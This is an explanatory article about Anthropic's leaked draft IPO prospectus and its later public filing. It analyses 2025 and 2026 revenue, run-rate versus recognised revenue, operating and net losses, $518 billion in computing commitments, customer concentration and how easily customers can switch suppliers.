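# Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus: revenue, losses and computing commitments

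## The leaked draft and how it came out

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it*, a Bloomberg News story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

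On 28 and 29 September 2026, Reuters reported the contents of a leaked confidential draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned first sale of shares to the public. As a private company, Anthropic had been able to keep its accounts confidential. The draft put 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion, the operating loss at $8.06 billion and the net loss at nearly $42 billion. It also listed $518 billion of computing commitments, which are signed agreements to buy or lease cloud services, chips and data-centre capacity in future years.

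### Form S-1 and the confidential draft

Before an initial public offering (IPO), a company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes the two parts of the basic registration form, Form S-1. Part I is the prospectus, the legal selling document, which the company must deliver to everyone who is offered or buys the shares. It covers the business, its finances, its management and the risks it faces, and it includes audited accounts. Part II contains exhibits and other material that the company must file with the SEC but need not give to investors. Journalists tend to use "S-1" and "prospectus" interchangeably, which matters little here because the figures at issue belong to Part I.

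Companies once had to make even the first draft of an IPO filing public. *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a company that filed and then abandoned its offering had already publicly disclosed its business and its failed attempt, which could hurt its reputation, valuation and later fundraising. In 2012 Congress let "emerging growth companies", a category meant for smaller businesses, submit drafts for private review. SEC staff extended this option to all companies in July 2017. Anthropic left the "emerging growth company" box unticked on the cover of its S-1, so it presumably relied on the 2017 change.

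Under this procedure, SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it in private. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires the company to promise to publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the meetings where a company and its banks pitch the shares to investors. Goodwin gave the same 15-day period in March 2025. If the offering went ahead, the figures were going to become public anyway, and the leak released them four weeks early.

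A draft prospectus is also less final than an annual report. The SEC lets a company leave out financial information that it reasonably believes it will not have to include in the public version, and staff comments can lead to changes in the rest. Even the version Anthropic eventually filed publicly carries a warning on its cover that the information in it "is not complete and may be changed".

Anthropic could say very little during the review. Securities law restricts how a company may "offer" shares during registration, and the SEC and the courts read "offer" broadly. According to the *quiet period* entry on the US government's website for investors, the term can cover communications that might only generate public interest in the company. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". Rule 135 gives companies one safe way to announce a planned offering, provided the notice contains only certain information,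 which does not include revenue or losses. The rule's text, *Notice of proposed registered offerings* in the eCFR (a continuously updated online copy of the federal regulations), allows the issuer's name, the type and amount of the securities, the expected timing, and a brief statement of the manner and purpose of the sale that does not name the banks.

The notice that Anthropic published under Rule 135 is therefore only two short paragraphs. It announces the confidential submission, describes it as an option to go public after the SEC finishes its review, and says the number of shares and the price have not been set. The rules still allowed ordinary business news, and Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, in the week before the leak. The company declined to comment on the first Reuters story about the draft and had not responded when the second appeared. Because the rules restrict what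 it can say, its silence is not evidence for or against the figures.

### From submission to listing

Anthropic made its confidential submission on 1 June 2026. The first big number from its accounts emerged in August, when Bloomberg News, citing documents it had seen, reported a 2025 net loss of almost $42 billion, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024. The same story, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said Anthropic was preparing to file publicly as soon as the end of August, but it did not do so until late October.

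The size of Anthropic's computing deals came out next, in September, when the technology news site The Information published its tally, *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. That total is within $1 billion of the leaked draft's, which suggests that both cover much the same contracts.

Two of the four headline figures had already been reported, at least roughly, when Wang (2026) covered the draft for Reuters on 28 September in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*. Wang presented the revenue and the operating loss as new. The story also explained most of the gap between the operating loss and the much larger net loss, which Bloomberg's figure had left unexplained. The next day, Reuters published a second story, by Wang and Sabrina Valle, which the Utah broadcaster KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on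 deals*. It broke the commitments down by supplier and quoted some of the contract terms.

Reuters saw the document but did not publish it, and neither story explains how the agency obtained it or which revision it was. Most articles that carried the numbers that week relied on Reuters's reading of the document. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, wrote that The Next Web had not seen the prospectus, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, credited Reuters for Fortune's figures.

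Later documents support that reading where they allow a check. On 21 October, Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, including an accounting charge of $72 billion, based on a draft with accounts for that period. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly five days later. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) reported the same net loss from that filing, with a charge of $72.4 billion.

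When Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, it named the Nasdaq exchange and the ticker symbol ANT but still gave no price or number of shares. The filing also showed that the leaked figures had quickly become outdated. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026, about three and a half times the total for 2025.

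The road show could begin on 10 November at the earliest, 15 days after 26 October. Anthropic amended the filing on 2, 10 and 17 November. Such amendments can matter to more than the price. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of computing contracts, relies on the 10 November amendment for the conditions under which Anthropic may end its largest cloud deals. The shares began trading on 19 November.

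### The leaked figures

The amounts below come from the two September Reuters stories, except for the exact operating loss. Wang put it at "more than $8 billion", while Dina and Nolan both reported $8.06 billion.

| Item | Amount in the leaked draft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | Sales counted in the year's accounts, about 12 times the 2024 figure |
| Operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion | The cost of running the business for the year |
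| Computing and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion | The part of those expenses that went on computing, more than half |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.06 billion | Operating expenses minus revenue |
| Accounting charge, 2025 | about $34 billion | A rise in the estimated value of financing that could turn into Anthropic shares |
| Net loss, 2025 | nearly $42 billion | The final loss after every item |
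| Cash and short-term investments, 31 December 2025 | $20.28 billion | Money in hand, or soon available, at the end of the year |
| Revenue from two customers, 2025 | nearly a quarter | The share of sales that depended on two buyers |
| Computing commitments | at least $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners over a decade |
| Firm part of those commitments | about 80% | The share that Anthropic cannot cancel, or must pay for even if it uses less |

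Three of these rows are easy to confuse, and the confusion is expensive, since the largest is nine times the smallest. Revenue here means recognised revenue: sales that accounting rules assign to a period that has ended, as opposed to run-rate revenue, which multiplies recent sales up to a full year. Subtracting the costs of running the business from revenue gives the operating result. The net result then takes in everything else, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financing instruments. With Anthropic's figures the sums are:

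- Operating loss: $12.65 billion − $4.59 billion = $8.06 billion
- Net loss: $8.06 billion + about $34 billion = about $42 billion

The $4.59 billion in the first line is calculated from the other two numbers and is consistent with Reuters' "nearly $4.6 billion". The second line is less precise because Reuters rounded both the charge and the net loss, so nobody can work out from the leak how much interest, tax or investment income lay between them.

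About four-fifths of the net loss came from revaluing financing that could become Anthropic shares. The estimated value of that financing rose, and the accounts recorded the rise as a loss although no money left the company. Wang made this point, but earlier the story describes the excluded items as "writedowns of various liabilities", which is confusing because writing down a liability produces a gain, and Anthropic's liabilities went up.

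Some coverage treated the whole net loss as money spent. Nolan, for example, wrote that the company was "burning cash—losing $42 billion last year". The operating loss is a much better guide to how much cash the business used, but it can also include non-cash costs, such as pay in shares.

The choice of measure affects how fast Anthropic's losses appear to have grown, as well as how large they appear. Its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.7. Its net loss grew fivefold over the same period, according to Bloomberg's figures. A reader who sees only the growth in net loss will overestimate how fast the operating loss grew.

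### A decade, not a year

The first Reuters story misstated when Anthropic planned to spend the $518 billion. Wang wrote "in coming year". The missing "the" suggests a slip for "in coming years", but copies of the story repeated the wording, and at least one made it more definite. The Korea Times ran Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) under a summary that places the obligations "next year".

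The second story, in the KSL copy, corrects this without mentioning it. It gives Anthropic's expected spending as at least $518 billion "over a decade", and the contract dates support that. The commitment to Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033, the one to Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036, and the one to Microsoft from November 2026 to May 2033. Reuters repeated the ten-year span in October.

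The one-year reading should have looked wrong even without those dates. It implied that Anthropic would spend, within twelve months, about 113 times its 2025 revenue and about 25 times the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of that year. Spread evenly over ten years, $518 billion is about $52 billion a year, still seven times what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025, though the payments need not be even. Actual spending in the first half of 2026 was nearly $9 billion, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier.

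## Revenue: $4.6 billion in a year against a $47 billion run rate

When Anthropic submitted the draft prospectus in June 2026, Quartz reported a revenue run rate of $47 billion, up from "the $10 billion in annual revenue it posted the prior year". The leaked draft put 2025 revenue at less than half of that $10 billion. The public filing confirmed the lower number, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives as $4.585 billion. The $47 billion was an annualized figure based on recent revenue, and the $10 billion was almost certainly the run rate at the end of 2025, rounded up and mislabelled as a year's revenue.

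### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Anthropic charges some customers by usage and sells subscriptions to others. It records revenue as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a subscriber pays $1,200 at the start of December for a year's access, the company records $100 in December and the rest over the next eleven months.

Run-rate revenue is what twelve months would bring if sales stayed exactly at their latest level. Accounting rules do not define it, so each company picks its own formula. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the usual method is to multiply the latest month by 12. Anthropic's is slightly different. In May, Willison quoted a description of it by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had it from an unnamed source. Anthropic set out the same formula in its amended filing of 10 November, according to Ehsan (2026), in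 *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

Run-rate revenue = (usage fees for the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, one day short of a year. A 28-day period always contains four weekends, while a calendar month can contain four or five.

Recognised revenue and annual run rate are about the same for a business with steady sales, but they differ when sales grow quickly. Suppose a company doubles its sales every quarter and sells $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million in the four quarters of a year. Its recognised revenue for the year is $1.5 billion. Doubling every quarter means growing about 26% a month, so December sales are about $330 million, an annual run rate of about $4 billion. If the doubling continues, the run rate reaches about $12.6 billion the following May. Both figures are accurate, even though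 the run rate is then more than eight times the revenue of the last full year.

Anthropic's run rate in May 2026 was about ten times its $4.6 billion in revenue for a year. The run rate was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Company announcements that Willison collected put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, above $30 billion in early April 2026 and above $47 billion in May.

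Anthropic's accounts show that it recognised $11.555 billion of revenue between April and June 2026. Four quarters at that level would make $46.2 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate announced in the middle of the period. Sales also exceeded the company's forecasts. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, reported that it had told investors to expect $10.9 billion for that quarter. The Next Web reported a forecast run rate of more than $50 billion by the end of July, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the July figure at more than $65 billion.

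A run rate is still weaker evidence than audited revenue. One strong month can push it up, and customers who pay by usage can cut back immediately. Anthropic cautions in the 10 November filing that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The figure can also include revenue from customers whom Anthropic later finds breaking its usage policies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic estimates such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, this would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

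### Twelvefold growth

Anthropic began selling commercially in 2023 and made $41 million that year, then $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The growth from 2024 to 2025 is:

- As a multiple: $4,585 million ÷ $386 million = 11.9, or roughly twelvefold
- As a percentage: ($4,585 million − $386 million) ÷ $386 million = 10.88, or 1,088%

The percentage increase is always 100 points lower than the multiple expressed as a percentage, because it leaves out the original amount. Rounding can also change such large growth rates. Nolan describes revenue in the first half of 2026 as "roughly 13.5 times" the year-earlier figure, which fits the rounded amounts of $16.3 billion and $1.2 billion. The exact amounts, $16.286 billion and $1.163 billion, give 14 times, or the 1,300% increase that Anthropic states.

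### Gross and net revenue

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers and keep a share of the price. Anthropic can record these sales gross, counting everything the customer paid as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, or net, counting only the part it receives. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on whether Anthropic is the principal, which provides the product itself, or an agent in a sale that someone else makes.

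Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Gross reporting shows $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while net reporting shows $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but the profit margin is higher under net reporting. A $16 profit is 16% of $100 and 20% of $80.

Anthropic reports its revenue gross. Patience described this in June, before the accounts were public, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found it in the public filing. OpenAI reports sales of its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud net, because it regards Microsoft as the main provider in those sales. Patience estimates that OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar a customer spends through Azure, while Anthropic would count the whole dollar.

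This makes the two companies' revenue hard to compare. In October, Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* ("AI trade: growth starts to fall short of expectations", 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Investors had expected about $70 billion, and Huxiu attributed the shortfall mainly to how OpenAI recognises revenue. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on the same date. Anthropic's apparent lead of $21 billion is therefore the difference between its own mostly gross figure and OpenAI's partly net one.

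Restating Anthropic's revenue would probably not close that gap. If half of its sales went through marketplaces, net revenue would be 10% lower than gross with the cloud companies keeping 20% of those sales, and 25% lower with them keeping 50%. Patience estimates that OpenAI's revenue figure leaves out four-fifths of each Azure sale, so restating it could make a bigger difference, depending on how much Microsoft sells.

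Patience also expected the gap between Anthropic's run rate and its audited revenue to become one of the most discussed points in the filing. The choice between reporting revenue gross or net turned out to explain little or none of that gap. The May run rate closely matches second-quarter revenue, which leaves timing as the reason for the difference between $4.6 billion and $47 billion.

### Revenue by quarter

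Annual totals don't show how unevenly Anthropic grew. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes third-quarter revenue from the amended filing of 2 November, and *AI: Anthropic’s S-1* (Parekh, 2026) gives the figure for early 2025. Subtracting the other three quarters from the 2025 total leaves about $2.04 billion for the last quarter.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Dollars added |
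|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | – | – |
| April–June 2025 | $787 million | 109% | $0.4 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1,382 million | 76% | $0.6 billion |
| October–December 2025 | about $2,040 million | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4,731 million | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11,555 million | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956 million | 47% | $5.4 billion |

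The drop in growth from 144% to 47% attracted most of the attention, but Anthropic had also grown at a rate close to 47% in late 2025, just before its sales more than doubled in two successive quarters. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the third quarter of 2026 was the first in which Anthropic's sales rose by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

Growth within the quarter was even weaker. Anthropic had shown investors a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion in mid-October, and Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued from it that sales barely grew between July and September. Quarterly totals can hide this. The July-to-September total would have been much higher than the April-to-June total even if sales had stopped growing in July, because the earlier total included April's much lower sales.

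Zhao, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* ("Anthropic's results: good, but not good enough"), reports a calculation by the financial blog ZeroHedge. A run rate of $65 billion at the end of July implies sales of about $5.4 billion that month. This leaves $11.4 billion for August and September together, which requires growth of only 3.4% a month. Treating the $65 billion as the rate on the last day of July, rather than the month's average, raises the required growth to 6.6%. Using the final revenue figure, which was slightly higher than the preliminary one, in the first calculation gives 4.3%. Ehsan's estimate of $71 billion for the end of September implies similar growth, about 4.5% a month. By comparison, the run rate grew by about 33% a month between the end of 2025 and the end of July.

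### Why growth slowed

Anthropic quantified only one cause of the slowdown. It said that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that money back would raise quarterly growth from 47% to 52%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the fall from 144%. Even this may overstate their effect, because some customers probably used Claude more when it became cheaper.

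Others pointed to competition. Huxiu noted that OpenAI released a new model in July, that Meta and Microsoft, both important customers, had begun to use more of their own AI tools, and that Chinese developers were offering open models at low prices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blamed Anthropic's products, saying that users had disliked several versions of its Opus model and that data retention was a problem with its more powerful Fable model. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. These claims are hard to test against Anthropic's sales history, which includes only two earlier third quarters with sizeable sales, both with very rapid growth.

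Spending data suggest that demand also paused across the market. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest AI buyers peaked in July, based on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses collected by the payments company Ramp. Zhao cites Ramp data in which usage kept rising while spending was flat at best, and attributes the gap to falling prices per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies meter usage. These figures cover AI suppliers in general, so a loss of customers to OpenAI cannot fully explain them.

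Anthropic may have chosen to give up some of the lost revenue. According to Huxiu, the company restricted sales connected with distillation, in which a customer uses one model's answers to train another. These sales may overlap with the revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's usage policies.

October's figures support the temporary explanations. The run rate rose 14% to about $81 billion by the end of the month, after Opus 5.5 came out in late September. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's sales also respond quickly to new models. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that more than 80% of current revenue came from models no more than six months old. This dependence on new models means that a disappointing one can hurt sales just as quickly.

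One month is weak evidence of a recovery. Huxiu, citing a Reuters report based on accounts from people at the October investor meeting, says Anthropic still expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. To reach that from $81 billion in two months, the run rate would have to grow about 17% a month, faster than in October. The company was more cautious in its public filing. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it does not expect comparable growth to continue and cannot promise "that it will continue to grow at all".

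### What customers pay for

Anthropic's filing describes three main products, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The Claude Platform gives developers direct access to the models so they can build their own software, such as a shop's customer service bot. Claude Code plans, writes, tests and corrects computer programs. Claude Cowork does office work by reading files and operating other applications. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Claude Cowork with Claude.ai, its chat application.

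The available revenue breakdowns come from different dates and divide the business differently. Patience estimated in June 2026 that businesses provided about 80% of revenue. According to the same article, Claude Code's run rate was more than $2.5 billion in February, when the company's total was $14 billion, so its share was about 18%. Coding as a whole probably accounted for more, because developers can also write code with tools that other companies build on the Platform.

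Business users who do not write code spend much less, averaging under $75 a month each, according to the filing. At that rate, a company would need more than 110 of them to spend $100,000 a year. Even so, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers above $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million.

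### Net revenue retention

To calculate net revenue retention, a company usually takes all its customers from a year earlier and divides what they spend now by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers don't count. Anthropic reported about 900% as of 30 September 2026, so its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

This shows that growth came from existing customers as well as new ones. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times that of the same quarter of 2025. If the retention figure covers all customers over a similar period, those who were already buying a year earlier supplied about 73% of the quarter's revenue.

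The retention figure does not measure how many customers stayed or whether the sales were profitable. For example, three customers might each have spent $100 a year ago. If one has since left, one still spends $100, and the third now spends $2,600, their total spending has risen from $300 to $2,700. Retention is then 900%, even though a third of the customers left and all the growth came from one.

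It is also a poor guide to future growth. In September 2025 Claude Code had been on general sale for only a few months, and Cowork did not exist, so many customers started from a low base. The year also included the exceptional first half of 2026. If the customers of September 2026 increased their spending ninefold again, they alone would bring in about $153 billion a quarter, or more than $600 billion a year.

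## Dependence on a few customers

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Wang's report on the leaked draft. Anthropic did not name them. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* ("Anthropic's prospectus confesses everything", 2026) that each accounted for 12% of revenue. Wang also reported a warning that many of Anthropic's largest customers had no long-term contract and could cut or stop their spending.

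Customer concentration is the share of a company's revenue that comes from its largest customers. When it is high, a single customer can remove a large part of sales by leaving or buying less, and can use that threat to push for lower prices.

### The 10% rule

Anthropic had little choice about disclosing the two customers. US accounting rules require a public company to report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. The accounting firm EY reproduces the rule in its guide *Segment reporting* (2026). The company must state the revenue from each such customer and identify the part of the business that made the sales, but it need not name the customer. The requirement applies only to annual accounts.

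Companies under common control count as one customer. In EY's example, a supplier makes 6% of its sales to one subsidiary of a group and 7% to another, so it must report the group as a 13% customer. Who counts as the customer is less clear when a company sells through a middleman. EY thinks that when an independent agent sells insurance, the customer is the person who buys the policy.

The SEC used to require companies to name a customer if losing it would seriously harm the company, but many still withheld the name. Akamah's *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* studied 3,866 US companies between 1999 and 2013 and found that on average 42% of disclosures left major customers unnamed. In 2020 the SEC replaced its list of required items with example topics that a company must cover if they are material to understanding its business. Dependence on customers is one of these topics,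 but the new rules do not specifically require names.

Companies that withhold customers' names usually say that competitors could use them. Akamah found some support for this. Companies with many private rivals, which do not have to publish such information themselves, withheld names more often, especially when sales to major customers appeared very profitable. But the same pattern held when those sales appeared very unprofitable, which suggests that some managers were hiding bad deals. Anthropic's decision not to name its customers is therefore weak evidence about how good its deals with them were.

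Investors lose information when a company doesn't name its major customers. Akamah found that when a major customer got into financial trouble, the supplier's share price followed the customer's less closely if the supplier had not named that customer.

### Who the two customers were

Reports from 2025 identified two AI coding tools, Cursor (from the start-up Anysphere) and GitHub Copilot (from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub), as major Anthropic customers. Both offer Claude to their users. In July, The Information described Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. A month later, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* named both tools, citing people familiar with the matter, and put their combined spending at about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion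 revenue run rate.

QbitAI is more cautious. It attributes the $1.2 billion figure to The Information, which had not confirmed who the two customers were, and says some investors had guessed Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Later coverage, such as PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, presents the two names as fact.

The figures are inconclusive. VentureBeat says the two tools supplied "nearly a quarter" of Anthropic's income, but $1.2 billion is 30% of $4 billion. It is 24% of $5 billion, a later run rate that the article also mentions. The $1.2 billion is also an annualised figure from mid-2025, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly $1.1 billion that two 12% customers would have paid over the whole year.

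An equal split would also have been hard for Cursor to afford. It would have paid Anthropic about $600 million a year, but its annualised revenue was $500 million in May 2025, according to *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, by the research firm Sacra. A start-up can pay more than it earns by spending investors' money to grow, and Cursor's revenue may have risen by the summer.

If one of the two customers was GitHub Copilot, Anthropic should have counted Microsoft as the customer under the common-control rule. The 12% would then include anything else Microsoft bought for its own use.

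The two customers were probably not cloud marketplaces, which resell Claude to many businesses. In the 2026 figures, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the three marketplaces, so at least one of them must have handled about 15% or more. Yet no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic therefore appears to count the businesses that buy through a marketplace as its customers, which fits its practice of recording these sales gross. It probably did the same in 2025.

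A coding tool is different because it buys Claude to build its own product. It counts as one customer however many programmers use it.

The coverage of Anthropic's later filings gives percentages but not the customers' names. Cursor remains a likely candidate because The Information separately reported that it was a major customer. GitHub Copilot is a plausible but weaker candidate.

### What losing one customer would cost

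A quarter of $4.6 billion is $1.15 billion. At QbitAI's figure of 12% each, the two customers paid about $550 million each, or $1.1 billion together. The table shows what Anthropic's 2025 results would have been without one or both of them if its costs had stayed the same.

| | 2025 as reported | Without one customer | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $4.03 billion | $3.48 billion |
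| Operating expenses | $12.65 billion | $12.65 billion | $12.65 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $8.61 billion | $9.16 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $1.82 | $2.10 |

Losing one customer would have increased the operating loss by about 7%, and losing both by about 14%. These are modest increases because Anthropic already spent far more than it earned. Its rapid growth would also have replaced the lost sales fairly quickly. At the end of 2025, a customer that provided 12% of revenue brought in about $245 million a quarter, while total revenue rose by about $660 million between the third and fourth quarters.

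Assuming fixed costs somewhat overstates the damage, because Anthropic could have used the freed computing capacity for other customers or for research, or bought less of it. This becomes harder as it commits more of its spending in advance. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its future computing spending regardless of usage, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

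### Concentration in 2026

Anthropic's largest customers made up a smaller share of revenue in 2026. The top five supplied about 25% in the first nine months, as Nolan reported from the public filing, compared with about 24% from two customers in 2025. No customer exceeded 10% in those nine months, so the two largest together supplied at most 20%. They must also have supplied at least 10%, because the two largest of five customers account for at least two-fifths of the five's total.

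Concentration also fell during the year. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. For their nine-month share to be 25%, their first-half share must have been about 29%.

Anthropic had more money at stake with each large customer, though. The top five customers accounted for 21% of third-quarter revenue, or about $3.6 billion, an average of $710 million each in three months. Each of the two large customers in 2025 had paid about $550 million in the whole year.

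Anthropic was also much closer to breaking even in 2026, so losing a customer would have had a larger relative effect on its results. Rijo reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. Without the revenue from an average top-five customer, and with costs unchanged, the loss would have been almost $1.3 billion. The actual increase would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic was renting $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity that quarter and might have needed less of it.

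Below the top five, revenue was spread across many large accounts. The 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Sacra, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The roughly 250 customers that spent more than $10 million must have provided at least 30%, counting the top five's $8.3 billion for nine months and only $10 million for each of the others.

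Data from Ramp, the payments company, show a similar pattern. According to PYMNTS, the top 1% of customers provide 80% of enterprise revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, called this "a level of concentration risk unseen in any other software category we track". But 1% of a large customer base is many companies, and losing any one of them would usually matter little. The danger is that heavy users cut back at once, for example because a competitor releases a better model or companies tighten their AI budgets. The Ramp data cited earlier suggest that something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when spending by the heaviest AI buyers stopped growing.

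Anthropic also depends on the marketplaces. If one of them stopped selling Claude, its customers could still buy directly from Anthropic, but some might choose another model on the marketplace instead, since many businesses prefer to buy through a cloud supplier they already use. All three marketplace owners sell competing models and are also investors in Anthropic.

Overall, Anthropic depended less on individual buyers in 2026 than in 2025. It relied more on three marketplaces than on any group of five customers, but the available figures do not show whether its reliance on the marketplaces had grown.

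### How easily customers can switch

Large customers would pose less risk if they found it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (June 2026) scored Anthropic 9.2 out of 10 for revenue quality. It contrasted the company with consumer AI businesses, where "retention is behavioral rather than contractual", meaning that customers stay out of habit, without a contract to keep them.

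The public filing does not support this contrast, because many customers can leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, about 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges.

Sacra also reports that at the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, up from $10.8 billion in June. The increase may be partly because Anthropic was offering discounts to customers who agreed to minimum spending over several years. But revenue grew faster, so the contracted amount fell from 93% of quarterly revenue to 81%.

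Customers more likely stay because they like the product. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook argued in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that Claude's Opus 4.8 model could cost less per completed task than cheaper competitors. A model that gets more answers right saves customers from running a task again or paying someone to check it. VentureBeat also reported in 2025 that 66% of customers stayed with their supplier when they upgraded, although it described the cost of switching as relatively low.

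Rolfes explains why customers choose Claude but doesn't show that leaving would be expensive. Claude would lose its advantage if a competitor completed the same tasks more cheaply. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because any supplier could suddenly pull ahead.

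Large customers that make coding tools can quickly redirect their users to a competitor's model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Cursor and the software company JetBrains made it their default model in place of Anthropic's Sonnet 4, though users could still select Claude. Sacra estimated that GPT-5 cost 40% to 45% as much to run as Sonnet 4 on average. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both let users choose among models from several companies, so neither has to rebuild its product to send work to another company's model.

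Some customers have developed their own models. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This gives Cursor more control over its costs and makes it less dependent on Anthropic. Huxiu reported that Meta and Microsoft have also begun to use more of their own AI tools.

Anthropic can also drive customers away by competing with them. Claude Code competes with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which reviews contracts as Spellbook's product does, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra. Claude Code and similar products also bring Anthropic direct customers, so the company may gain more than it loses.

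None of these examples shows a large customer leaving Anthropic completely. Companies often use Anthropic and OpenAI side by side and move work between them as new models come out, so customers are more likely to cut their spending than to stop it. Anthropic also kept growing after Cursor changed its default, with quarterly revenue more than doubling between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. This suggests that growth elsewhere more than made up for any loss from Cursor, though nobody outside the two companies knows how much Cursor's spending changed.

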